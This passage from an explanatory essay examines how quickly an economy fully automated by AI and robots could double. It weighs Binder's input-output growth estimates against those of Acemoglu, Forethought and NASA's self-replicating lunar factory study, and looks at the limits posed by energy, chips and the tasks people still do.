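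Imas's example assumes that a few people receive all the income, that they want a fixed amount of goods, and that nobody taxes them to support everyone else. Changing any of these assumptions weakens the objection. In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices, but people can still grow richer if they own a constant share of the capital. The reply assumes that firms and governments will keep wanting more capacity for many doublings, and that citizens will tolerate an economy that consumes so little of what it makes. Rivalry makes these assumptions more plausible for a few doublings than for dozens.

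People might also insist on human teachers, therapists or performers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if a quarter of goods and services had to come from people, and other goods were poor substitutes for them, automating the rest would raise output about eightfold. For growth to average 30% a year, that increase would have to happen within about eight years.

### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

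Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects AI to add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, or about 0.1% a year. That is far less growth than an economy would need to double every year or two, but he is estimating the effect of something much smaller than full automation.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a rule for adding up small improvements across an economy. The gain in total productivity is the share of economic activity that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving there. Acemoglu estimates that 20% of the work Americans do is exposed to AI, and that using AI would be profitable for 23% of that. Where firms do use it, he estimates that it cuts total costs by 14.4%. The gain is therefore

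0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66%

over ten years. Allowing for extra investment raises the effect on GDP to between 0.93% and 1.16%. He then argues that these figures are probably too high, because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the productivity gain to 0.53%.

Only 4.6% of work changes in this calculation (20% × 23%), compared with all of it in the AK model. But the small share explains only part of the gap. If AI affected every task and still saved 14.4%, the same rule would give a productivity gain of 14.4%, or about 1.4% a year for ten years. The rest of the gap arises because Acemoglu's calculation has AI making existing work somewhat cheaper just once, while full automation allows machines to build more machines and the workers to run them, so the gains compound. His rule also works best for small changes and isn't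 suitable for estimating what would happen if human labour were no longer scarce.

His inputs can also be questioned. The savings come from experiments published in 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which may not be a good guide to AI that writes text or code. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with different measures. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

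Acemoglu sets aside the possibility that AI will transform science because he thinks such large advances are unlikely within ten years. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* argues that this leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. The criticism is fair if we read his figure as a forecast of everything AI might do. But he assumes that AI will remain limited for the next ten years, while Hanson and the others assume that machines can already do nearly all the work.

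## How fast could a whole automated industry double?

The AK model summarizes how quickly machines can make more machines in a single number, *A*. Working out that number for a real economy requires tracing the steel in each machine back to the mill, and the electricity that ran the mill back to the power station. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which a set of industries can expand when they reinvest all their output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

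### Steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and its machines need no workers and never wear out. One machine can produce 100 tonnes of steel a year. A machine that makes other machines can build two a year, each containing 50 tonnes of steel.

One machine can build two machines a year, but those two contain 100 tonnes of steel, which takes another machine a year to produce. It therefore takes two machines to build two a year, so the whole economy grows at a rate of 2/2 = 1 a year and doubles in 8.3 months. Counting only the machine-making industry would give a rate of 2 a year and a doubling time of 4.2 months.

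That is this economy's von Neumann growth rate, and reaching it requires that half the machines make steel and the other half make machines. If more than half make steel, unused steel piles up, and if fewer than half do, the machine makers run short of steel.

For hundreds of industries, the same accounts take the form

*x* = *Ux* + *Wx* + *gEx*

where *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. The tables *U*, *W* and *E* give what each industry needs per unit of output: the materials and energy it uses up, the worn-out equipment it has to replace each year, and the equipment it owns. If every industry grows at rate *g*, the last term is the new equipment they need. Solving the equation gives the highest possible *g* and the mix of industries that achieves it.

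### Binder's estimate

The US government publishes most of the figures needed. Its input-output tables record, for example, how many dollars of steel go into each dollar of cars. These tables take years to compile, so the latest detailed set describes 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and Binder says he came within a couple of percentage points.

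Binder combined these sources in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), the first of four posts. His model divides the economy into 398 industries, replaces every worker with robots and computers, and keeps all other production methods as they were in 2017. Because many machines stand idle for much of the week, he calculated growth for four levels of machine use. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

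| Use of equipment | Free labour | Central robot and computer costs | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current: plants run as they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production: no idle machines during existing shifts | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 year) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency: day and night, as in wartime, with breaks for maintenance | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
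| Nonstop: every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the emergency and nonstop levels of use. His central result at the emergency level is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling time of ten and a half months.

The central case assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost all the time. For computing, Binder uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times that many. Since the server can run all the time and people work about 2,000 hours a year, one server can replace about 130 people. With its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs about $425,000, or roughly $3,300 for each worker replaced, about a fifth of what Erdil and Besiroglu assumed.

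In Binder's own table, a tenfold increase in these costs adds more than seven months to the doubling time at emergency use, which is hard to reconcile with his later claim that it would not affect growth significantly. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase doesn't cover the worst case. If computing needs were 100 times the central figure, the servers would cost over $300,000 for each worker replaced. That might not last, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling fast.

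Binder revised the post on 9 May 2026 to treat robots and computing more realistically, which moderately lowered the growth rates. The figures here are the revised ones.

In an economy growing this fast, construction would make up 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, up from 1.1%. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2%. Doubling the economy would mostly mean producing more buildings, machine tools and metals, so even free labour would raise the central rate only from 0.79 to 0.85.

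### Ore, energy and time

As miners use up the richest ores, they have to dig more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Because mining is such a small part of the economy, this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

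Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building the equipment for an economy four times the size would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 per year. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that replaced fossil fuels with electricity would grow more slowly, because solar and nuclear power take more capital to build. Using cost projections for 2030 from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 with nuclear power, which implies a doubling time of about a year and a half in either case. The solar figure is optimistic, because four hours of storage would not power a factory overnight.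 In his later essay, Binder says that at today's production costs the doubling time would be "closer to two years than one".

Construction delays also slow growth. Binder counts the average wait as half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. He says most factories take one to two years to build, but thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months. His best current example is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which he says took 168 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it took ten months, but they may be using different start or end dates.

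Even much longer waits would leave growth fast by today's standards. If new equipment took six months to start working and money spent on buildings was tied up for two years on average, the growth rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy would still double in a year and a half.

The last deduction is for consumption. Binder uses a formula from the economist Frank Ramsey, in which people choose how much to save by weighing consumption now against more consumption later:

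growth rate = (von Neumann rate - *ρ*) / *η*

Here *ρ* is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Most estimates of *η* lie between 1 and 2. With *ρ* = 0.10 and *η* = 1.5, a von Neumann rate of 0.59 gives growth of about 0.33, close to the 0.32 that Binder reports.

His combined results are:

| Deductions so far | Emergency use | Nonstop use |
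|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and equipment delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before consumption is deducted, the economy doubles in 14 months at emergency use and in nine months if the machines never stop. Deducting consumption lengthens those times to about 26 and 15 months.

Binder's essay also gives a simpler case, in which the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. At that pace, reinvesting everything would double the economy every ten months, so the 20-month figure seems to leave out the deductions for mining, energy and delays. With those included, the rate at emergency use is 0.59, and reinvesting half would double the economy in about 28 months.

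The deduction for energy also looks too small. Binder means it to cover a switch away from fossil fuels, but it lowers growth only to 0.70, while his own calculations for solar and nuclear power give 0.45 and 0.50. A doubling in about a year therefore depends on burning fossil fuels or on cheaper clean energy. An economy that ran entirely on solar or nuclear power and reinvested half its output would take about three years to double at emergency use, without counting construction delays. Its growth of 22% to 25% a year would be several times today's rate but below the 30% that marks an economic transition.

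All these rates apply only after machines have taken over the work. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted it thought Binder's analyses showed that such growth was possible but gave very little idea of how likely it was.

### Starting from today's economy

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only once it has the right mix of industries. Suppose the steel-and-machines economy starts with 100 machines, of which 90 can only make steel and 10 make machines. Those 10 build 20 machines a year, so the economy grows at only 20% a year at first, although its von Neumann rate is 100%.

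If every new machine is used to make more machines, the machine-making industry catches up with steel after about 1.1 years. By then it has grown ninefold, while steel output hasn't grown. Steel output then takes another 8.3 months to double, so its first doubling takes about 1.8 years.

The American economy starts out similarly unbalanced, with a lot of housing, retail and health care and little machine-making. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), Binder calculates the fastest way to change the mix while keeping consumption at or above today's level. He uses 71 broader industries because the calculation would be too slow with 398.

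Machinery and metal production double within months because they start out so small. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything needs energy, Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the size of the whole economy. Under emergency use, they would take this long to grow:

| Share of output saved | Construction delay | Time to double | Time to quadruple |
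|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | None | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

If plants kept their current hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even with maximum saving and no delays. Binder considers four to five years most plausible. The second doubling is faster because the economy then has more of the industries it needs. Saving more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the machine and metal industries can't expand any faster.

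Binder finds that converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. People are still using most of what exists, and some of it, such as housing, is of little use for building power stations.

A simpler calculation in the same post assumes that investors put a fixed share of today's output into a separate automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what America now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. Once the automated industry starts to compound, the size of the initial investment matters much less than the growth rate.

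These times are for an economy in which machines can do all the work from the start and someone with perfect foresight directs all investment. Real investors would make mistakes and might hesitate at first. But firms would probably have built many robots and automated factories before automation was complete, which would shorten the wait. In his essay, Binder suggests that prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery and builders, and that more people might work in factories during the boom.

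### Two rougher estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, comes to a similar doubling time with much simpler methods. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and expect change to come in three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** AI tells manual workers what to do and organises their firms. Better instructions double output, better-run firms triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold.
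- **Automated robot factories.** Robots take over the physical work and build more robots and factories.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things at a much faster pace.

For their main estimate of the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar compare the capital American manufacturers own with their annual output. In 2022, manufacturers' buildings and equipment were worth about 2.1 times the value they added in a year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that clever AI management would make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which cuts the estimate to about a year or less.

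They give less weight to a second estimate, based on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. They lengthen that time to allow for building new factories, then shorten it because AI would replace costly engineers and managers. This also gives about a year. But they end their appendix by saying that the first robot doublings would probably take "a few years", so they seem less certain than their headline figure suggests.

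The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks because their analyses aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their main method, Binder thanks Davidson for comments, and both analyses use American data on output and capital. Binder's is more thorough because it includes every supplier and doesn't need a guess about better management.

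MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration, described earlier, relies on construction times instead.

| Estimate | Method | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Input-output tables | 9 to 14 months | All output reinvested, with 2017 production methods |
| Forethought | Manufacturers' output compared with their capital | About a year | AI management makes equipment two to four times as productive |
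| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Illustration based on construction times | About two and a half years | Factories copy themselves in two years |

None of these is close to "a few months". Doubling every three months would require a growth rate of 2.8 a year, nearly five times Binder's 0.59.

### Getting down to a few months

Some of the gap might close through practice, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the cost of a robot halved, which would double the growth rate. If the cost halved every three doublings and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each. After four and a half years there would be 64 times as many robots as at the start, and the next doubling would take three months.

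This assumes that factories, mines and power stations get cheaper as quickly as robots do, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any one of them could slow the growth of the rest. They also had no reliable data on how robot costs fall as more robots are built, so they used figures from other industries.

An automated economy could also grow faster if its factories weren't designed around people. Binder's first estimate assumes today's production methods, which he agrees such an economy wouldn't use. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), he removes offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and other things that firms need only because they employ people. With construction as fast as the fastest that firms have already achieved, this raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and cuts the doubling time from about twelve months to about nine and a half.

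He adds three further changes:

- **Better management.** AI brings the average plant closer to the best ones in its industry.
- **Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.** In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would still be running when the economy was a billion times larger. It would make sense to build a flimsier one and put the savings into growth.
- **More labour and fewer machines.** Firms now buy expensive equipment to save on wages. Robots and computers would do the work for about 8% of today's wages, so firms could use simpler equipment and more robot labour.

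With all four changes, the growth rate rises to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year, so the economy doubles in about six months. Binder is most confident about removing what only people need. His upper figure for flimsier equipment relies on estimates that the AI system Claude made for each type of capital, and he has no measurements to support them.

American history offers some support for using more labour and fewer machines. Binder calculates that the von Neumann rate of the American economy, assuming labour is free, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, firms replaced workers with machines, which made the remaining workers more productive but required more capital per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern mill but needed less machinery, so it might be better suited to an economy with cheap robots.

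For goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity, Binder's model uses the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. If he limits this choice to goods he can compare in physical units, and also removes what only people need, the growth rate is 1.12 a year. With a wider range of goods, better management and flimsier equipment, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84, which means doubling in about four and a half to five months. His overall range for Part 3 is four to eight months if the economy reinvests everything, or eight to sixteen months if it reinvests half.

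Construction delays reduce how much better equipment speeds up growth. If new capital takes half a year to start working, an economy that would otherwise grow at a rate of 1 per year grows at about 0.70. Making its equipment twice as productive raises that by 61%, to 1.13. With a two-year delay, the same improvement raises growth by only 41%, from 0.43 to 0.60. The faster an economy grows, the more it gains from shortening construction delays compared with improving its machines.

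### Could it double in weeks?

Energy limits growth more than any other sector Binder tested. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), he finds that today's solar industry takes about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build it, counting all its suppliers. That caps growth at 0.64 a year, and the whole solar-powered economy grows at only 0.48 a year.

He then asks how quickly a power system could reproduce itself if engineers designed it only for that purpose. He proposes a thin plastic sheet with a light-absorbing layer, which robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. It would last one year instead of 25. Iron-based batteries would store energy overnight, and power lines would carry it 1,000 kilometres. The system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Including the factories that build it and their start-up time, it could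 double about every 16 days.

Binder's other designs double in nine to 23 days, and all of them double in less than about a month even with long transport delays. The world's power supply could double a few times before iodine and caesium ran short, although iodine is available in seawater and other panel designs might not need caesium.

Nobody has built this system. The panels depend on materials that companies have not yet produced at scale, and researchers have tested a key part of the batteries for only a few hundred hours. The result also covers only energy. With today's methods, making energy free would raise growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. At 1.5, the economy would double in five and a half months.

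An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* suggests that making everything smaller could also lead to very short doubling times. He argues that most industrial processes run five times faster if the equipment is five times smaller, though ovens and electric motors don't. He estimates that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. A miniature economy could build a full-sized one later.

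### Chips, waiting lists and prices

Commenters on Binder's first post discussed whether advanced chip production might become the main limit on growth, perhaps only after several doublings. The commenter who raised the question thought chips were unlikely to prevent fast growth but worth studying. Chipmakers' machines have long supply chains of their own, and it isn't obvious that more money would let all of those suppliers double every year.

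Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if computing turns out to be expensive. If chip plants take longer to build, firms can start more of them at once. An industry that needs a lot of equipment can also get it from machinery makers instead of producing it itself.

But a small share of cost doesn't prove that an input is easy to expand. Extra concrete can't make up for a shortage of chips for robots. Binder also admits that he hasn't studied the problem in detail. His transition model groups chips with other electronics, so it could miss a shortage of the most advanced ones. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, he names chips, robots and vehicles as products that might slow growth more than energy does. Older types of chip would be easier to mass-produce, but it is unclear whether they would be good enough to run the robots.

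Binder also argues that long waits for equipment don't rule out an economy that doubles every year, because most of the wait is a queue. Customers can wait years for a power transformer, a gas turbine or a ship, but a transformer takes about three months to make once work begins, and a ship's hull about a year. If manufacturers had enough capacity, customers would wait only for production.

This is a good answer for an economy that is growing steadily, because every industry would then have expanded to meet demand. It is less convincing for the first few years, when everyone would order the same equipment at once and the queues would probably get longer. Binder's transition model includes some of this effect, because industries can't produce more than their equipment allows, but it doesn't include the existing backlog of orders.

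Another objection is that input-output tables record dollars, while an economy needs physical things. The amount of steel a dollar buys depends on the price. As Binder points out, changing the price level doesn't affect the result. Suppose that in the steel-and-machines economy, steel costs $1,000 a tonne and a machine costs $200,000. Each dollar of machines then contains 25 cents of steel, and producing a dollar of steel a year takes $2 of machines. If the price of steel doubles, each dollar of machines contains 50 cents of steel, but producing a dollar of steel a year takes only $1 of machines. The two changes cancel out, so the growth rate is 1 a year at either price.

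This method works only if each industry makes one product and charges everyone the same price for it. Real industries make many products, and an average can hide one that is hard to expand. According to Binder, grouping the economy into 71 industries instead of 398 lowers the rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.71, so the level of detail seems to matter only moderately. But that comparison can't show what would happen with thousands of separate products. The equipment data also cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder has to assume that each smaller industry uses as much capital per dollar of output as the broad industry it belongs to.

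Imports add to the problem because Binder treats them as if they were made in the United States. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, but his calculation in effect assumes that American machinery makers could produce them with their usual mix of labour, materials and equipment.

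## How much human work remains in automated production?

Binder's model replaces every worker with robots and computers from the start. Automated production could already double its equipment in months only if such a fully automated system existed. Today's most automated factories still rely on people to design, supply and repair them, and no factory has built a complete copy of itself.

### Robots that build robots

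The best-known example of unattended production is FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine tools. The trade magazine Design World describes a complex of 22 factories where robots build other robots around the clock with nobody present. It quotes a vice-president of FANUC's American robotics business as saying that the company turns off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. According to Industrial Automation India, another trade publication, the production lines can run unattended for up to 30 days.

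FANUC describes varying levels of automation in its own factories. At the plants that make servo amplifiers, which control the power going to a robot's motors, robots do everything from mounting circuit boards and fans to testing. In the robot factory, assembled robots travel automatically to a test area and run continuously before inspection. But at a plant that makes machine tools, people still assemble spindles alongside robots.

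The company also has a factory that cuts shafts and flanges for its motors. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a process that runs automatically from the supply of materials through machining, cleaning and inspection to shipping. This factory is probably the closest of these plants to full automation, but it makes only a few kinds of part.

Industrial Automation India points out that people still handle preventive maintenance, programming and supervision, so the 30 days measure how long a line can run between visits. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a press report that you might see four people on a factory floor the size of a football field.

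Counting the people on the factory floor also misses the work that suppliers do. Suppose each robot takes 100 hours of human work, 20 at the robot maker and 80 at its suppliers. If the robot maker automated all its own work and its employees moved to the suppliers, the same number of people could build only 25% more robots (100/80).

FANUC's production figures also show how far its robots are from multiplying by themselves. When it built its 750,000th robot, it was making about 8,000 a month and had capacity for 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*. At that rate, which is no longer current, it would have taken nearly eight years to build another 750,000. More than a quarter of the capacity was idle, which suggests that a lack of orders was limiting production. Even if robots can build one another quickly, their number will not double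 every few months unless there is enough work they can do.

### What a factory would have to make for itself

In contrast to Design World, *Artificial Life* (2021) says in a passage on self-replicating systems that factories where robots construct other robots "have never existed in the real world". The two sources seem to use different standards. FANUC's robots help to build robots, but they don't make everything that goes into one.

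Von Neumann noticed that designing a machine that copies itself becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot.

Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system provides for itself. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a fully closed factory must make all its components and the tools needed to make them. NASA adds that the system must control the whole process. A factory that builds all its parts but depends on human engineers to run it has incomplete closure of information.

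Full closure is difficult because each machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines needed to make each kind add an average of 0.5 new kinds. Those machines add 500 kinds, the machines that make those kinds add another 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. With an average of 0.9, the total would be 10,000, and with an average of one or more, it would grow without limit.

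The world economy as a whole already has closure, meaning that it makes everything it needs, but only with human labor. According to NASA, nobody knew in 1982 how small an economy of machines could be and still have closure.

### A factory on the Moon

NASA's study came out of a workshop at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980, where a team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory to land on the Moon and build more of itself from lunar soil. Some robots would melt the soil into paving slabs with focused sunlight, and others would dig up soil for a chemical plant. Other sections of the factory would make the metals and minerals into parts and assemble them, and a roof of solar cells would supply the power.

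The factory would take a year to unpack and set up, then produce 100 tons of its own components each working year. The team assumed this replication time and estimated the equipment needed to achieve it. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tons, so 100 tons looked feasible, but NASA called the figures crude.

The doubling time may also be two calendar years rather than one. In the study's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, perhaps because a solar-powered factory would stop during the long lunar night. If factories doubled every working year, there would be 512 of them after ten working years, producing 51,200 tons a year.

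If all the factories worked together on one copy at a time, each new factory could start helping sooner. The number of factories would then grow at a continuous rate of about 100% per working year, doubling every 8.3 working months. After ten working years, there would be about 12,000 factories.

The study also calculated that a factory using only 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kg of soil for each kilogram of product to obtain all its materials. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry used, it would have to process nearly 3,000 kg. But in either case the factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing 14 kg or less. Most of the effort would go into the last few percent, so NASA suggested that it might be cheaper to make 90% to 95% on the Moon and send the rest from Earth.

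Engineers call the items a factory has to import "vitamin parts". Likely examples are electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Earlier studies found that space factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed, but those factories were not designed to copy themselves.

Importing a small share of a factory's mass works well for one factory but badly for exponential growth. If a 100-ton factory doubles ten times, it adds 102,300 tons. Importing just 4% of that from Earth means shipping about 4,100 tons, or 41 times the weight of the original factory. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) makes the same point about launch costs. It also explains that factory designers are tempted to import chips because the equipment for making them is heavy and copying it would take up much of the system's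 resources. NASA's seed design allowed only about three tons for making electronics, which now looks very optimistic.

A factory on Earth needs twice as many chips each time it doubles, though it doesn't have to launch them on a rocket.

### How far engineers have got

NASA proposed to develop a self-copying factory in four phases:

- **Phase A:** A robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy does the same.
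- **Phase B:** The robot also assembles other useful products.
- **Phase C:** The robot receives only metal bars, sheets and other industrial materials. The system has to make all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts.
- **Phase D:** The system starts from ore and soil.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) describes existing machines that assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated parts, as in Phase A. FANUC's shaft factory does some of the work of Phase C by turning metal into parts without people. But Phase C also requires the system to make its own lathes, grinders, warehouse equipment and controls.

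In 1980, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro outlined a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate self-replicating technology in *Self-replicating systems*. In 2021, Shubov wrote in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* that nobody had yet built a self-replicating factory and that nobody could say how long building one would take.

Shubov proposes a less ambitious factory, which people would operate and which would get most of its complicated machinery from Earth. By "doubling" he means that the factory doubles its mass, energy production and machine production, without making an exact copy of itself. He doesn't calculate how long this would take, but he does estimate how long industrial machines take to process their own weight in material, which is much shorter than a doubling time. For example, a 25-ton machine for making thin steel pipe takes two days, and a machine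 for making nuts takes 10 to 26 days. A piece of metal usually passes through about five machines, so he puts the total at 12 to 20 days.

This is close to Hanson's "few weeks", but it covers only the shaping and assembly of parts. If the shaping and assembly machines made up a tenth of the factory's weight, they would need 120 to 200 days to process the whole factory's weight in material. The rest of the factory would also have to mine and refine the metal fast enough to keep up. More flexible machines can be far slower. One of the metal printers Shubov lists weighs 600 kg and prints at most 5 cubic centimetres an hour, so it would take about 21 months to print its own weight in steel.

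His factory also faces the shortage of workers. He expects the number of people needed to operate it to slightly less than double each time the factory doubles. He also thinks the system for shaping and assembling parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years to design.

More recent designs also accept compromises. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) estimates how much of itself a spacecraft weighing less than 100 kg could copy, without aiming for complete replication. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) aims for full closure of materials, using material from asteroids, and favours simple technology that needs few rare materials. It proposes nuclear power so that a lunar factory could run through the night. These designs exist only on paper, so they can show that a factory might be able to copy itself, but not how often it would break down.

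### What general-purpose robots can do

A self-copying factory would need machines that can repair equipment, connect pipes and deal with faults, not just repeat the same movement. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense.

In August 2026, Binder wrote that newer robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Prices had also fallen. The robot maker Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But the economy still had few autonomous robots, and the factories and machines needed to automate production did not exist.

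Binder argues that automation is limited by a lack of intelligence rather than by hardware. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and more recently to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook in place of a hand. If a person can do skilled work with such crude equipment, a capable AI should be able to do it too.

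These examples are good evidence that robots don't need perfect hands, but weaker evidence that robots will be cheap and reliable enough to run a factory. People used remote control mainly where nobody could be present, and would put up with slow and expensive machines there. Small error rates also add up. If a repair has 50 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes only 61% of repairs without a mistake. Robots could check and redo their work, but people would still have to deal with the faults they can't fix.

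### If people still do one task in twenty

Growth could speed up greatly before machines did every task. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. Production could then grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it.

Suppose 100 people do 20 tasks, with five people on each, and every product needs all 20 tasks in fixed proportions. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 100 people can move to the last one and do 20 times as much of it as before. Output can then rise 20-fold once there are enough machines for the other tasks, but adding more machines after that doesn't raise it further.

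The limit depends on how much of the work remains, rather than on how many tasks remain. If the last task had taken up 20% of everyone's working hours, output could grow only fivefold. The limit also depends on how many people can do the remaining work. If only a fifth of the 95 displaced workers could learn the last task, 24 people would do it instead of five, and output could rise only 4.8-fold. If none of them could learn it, output couldn't rise at all. This could be a serious problem if the last tasks were ones that take years to learn, such as designing chips or commissioning power stations.

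An economy that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in 4.3 years. Binder thinks people would probably have found a way to automate the remaining tasks by then. He may be right, but those tasks would presumably be the hardest to automate.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, are less optimistic about partial automation. They build on cost disease, an effect observed by the economist William Baumol. When productivity grows much faster in one industry than in others, its products get cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Slow-improving industries then take up more of the economy and hold back its growth. Farming has followed this pattern, as has manufacturing in many countries.

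In their model, the economy combines many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and machines do some of them while people do the rest. Let *h* be the share of tasks that people still do, and let *σ* measure how easily the economy can use more of one task to make up for less of another. When *σ* is 0, it needs the tasks in fixed proportions, as in the example with 100 workers. If people start out doing everything and their number stays constant, the most that extra machines can do is multiply output by

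(1/*h*)^(1/(1 - *σ*))

as long as *σ* is less than 1. This gives the following limits:

| Share of tasks people still do | Limit with fixed proportions (*σ* = 0) | Limit with some flexibility (*σ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Binder's figure of 20 is therefore the lowest limit this model gives for one task in 20. With some flexibility, output could grow much further, although growth would slow well before output reached the limit. When *σ* is 0.5, doubling the machines still raises output by 90% after output has risen 20-fold, but by only 33% after it has risen 200-fold.

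Over a longer period, growth depends on how fast people can automate what is left. If the share of tasks that people do shrinks at a steady rate *θ*, output eventually grows at

*θ* / (1 - *σ*)

or as fast as the machines can multiply, if that is slower. To keep output doubling every two years, the share of tasks left to people would have to halve every two years with fixed proportions, or every four years with *σ* at 0.5.

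The arguments of Binder and of Aghion and colleagues are therefore compatible. Automating 95% of the work would allow several quick doublings, but fast growth could last only if people kept automating the remaining 5%. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which the economy approaches full automation while growing at a steady rate. Workers there still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few things they do are essential and expensive.

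Binder accepts that cost disease is real but says it wouldn't stop physical production from growing. If people insisted on human singers and babysitters, those services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods and might even make up most of GDP. But a steelworks doesn't need those services to make steel, so the number of machines could keep doubling.

This is a good reply for services that people buy for themselves, but not for human work that goes into making the machines, such as repairing a chip plant or certifying a reactor. A shortage of people for those jobs would slow physical production as well as GDP growth.

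### Why past automation didn't speed up growth

Machines have taken over a great deal of factory work in the past century, yet the world economy hasn't started doubling every few years. Some people take this as evidence that more automation won't make it do so.

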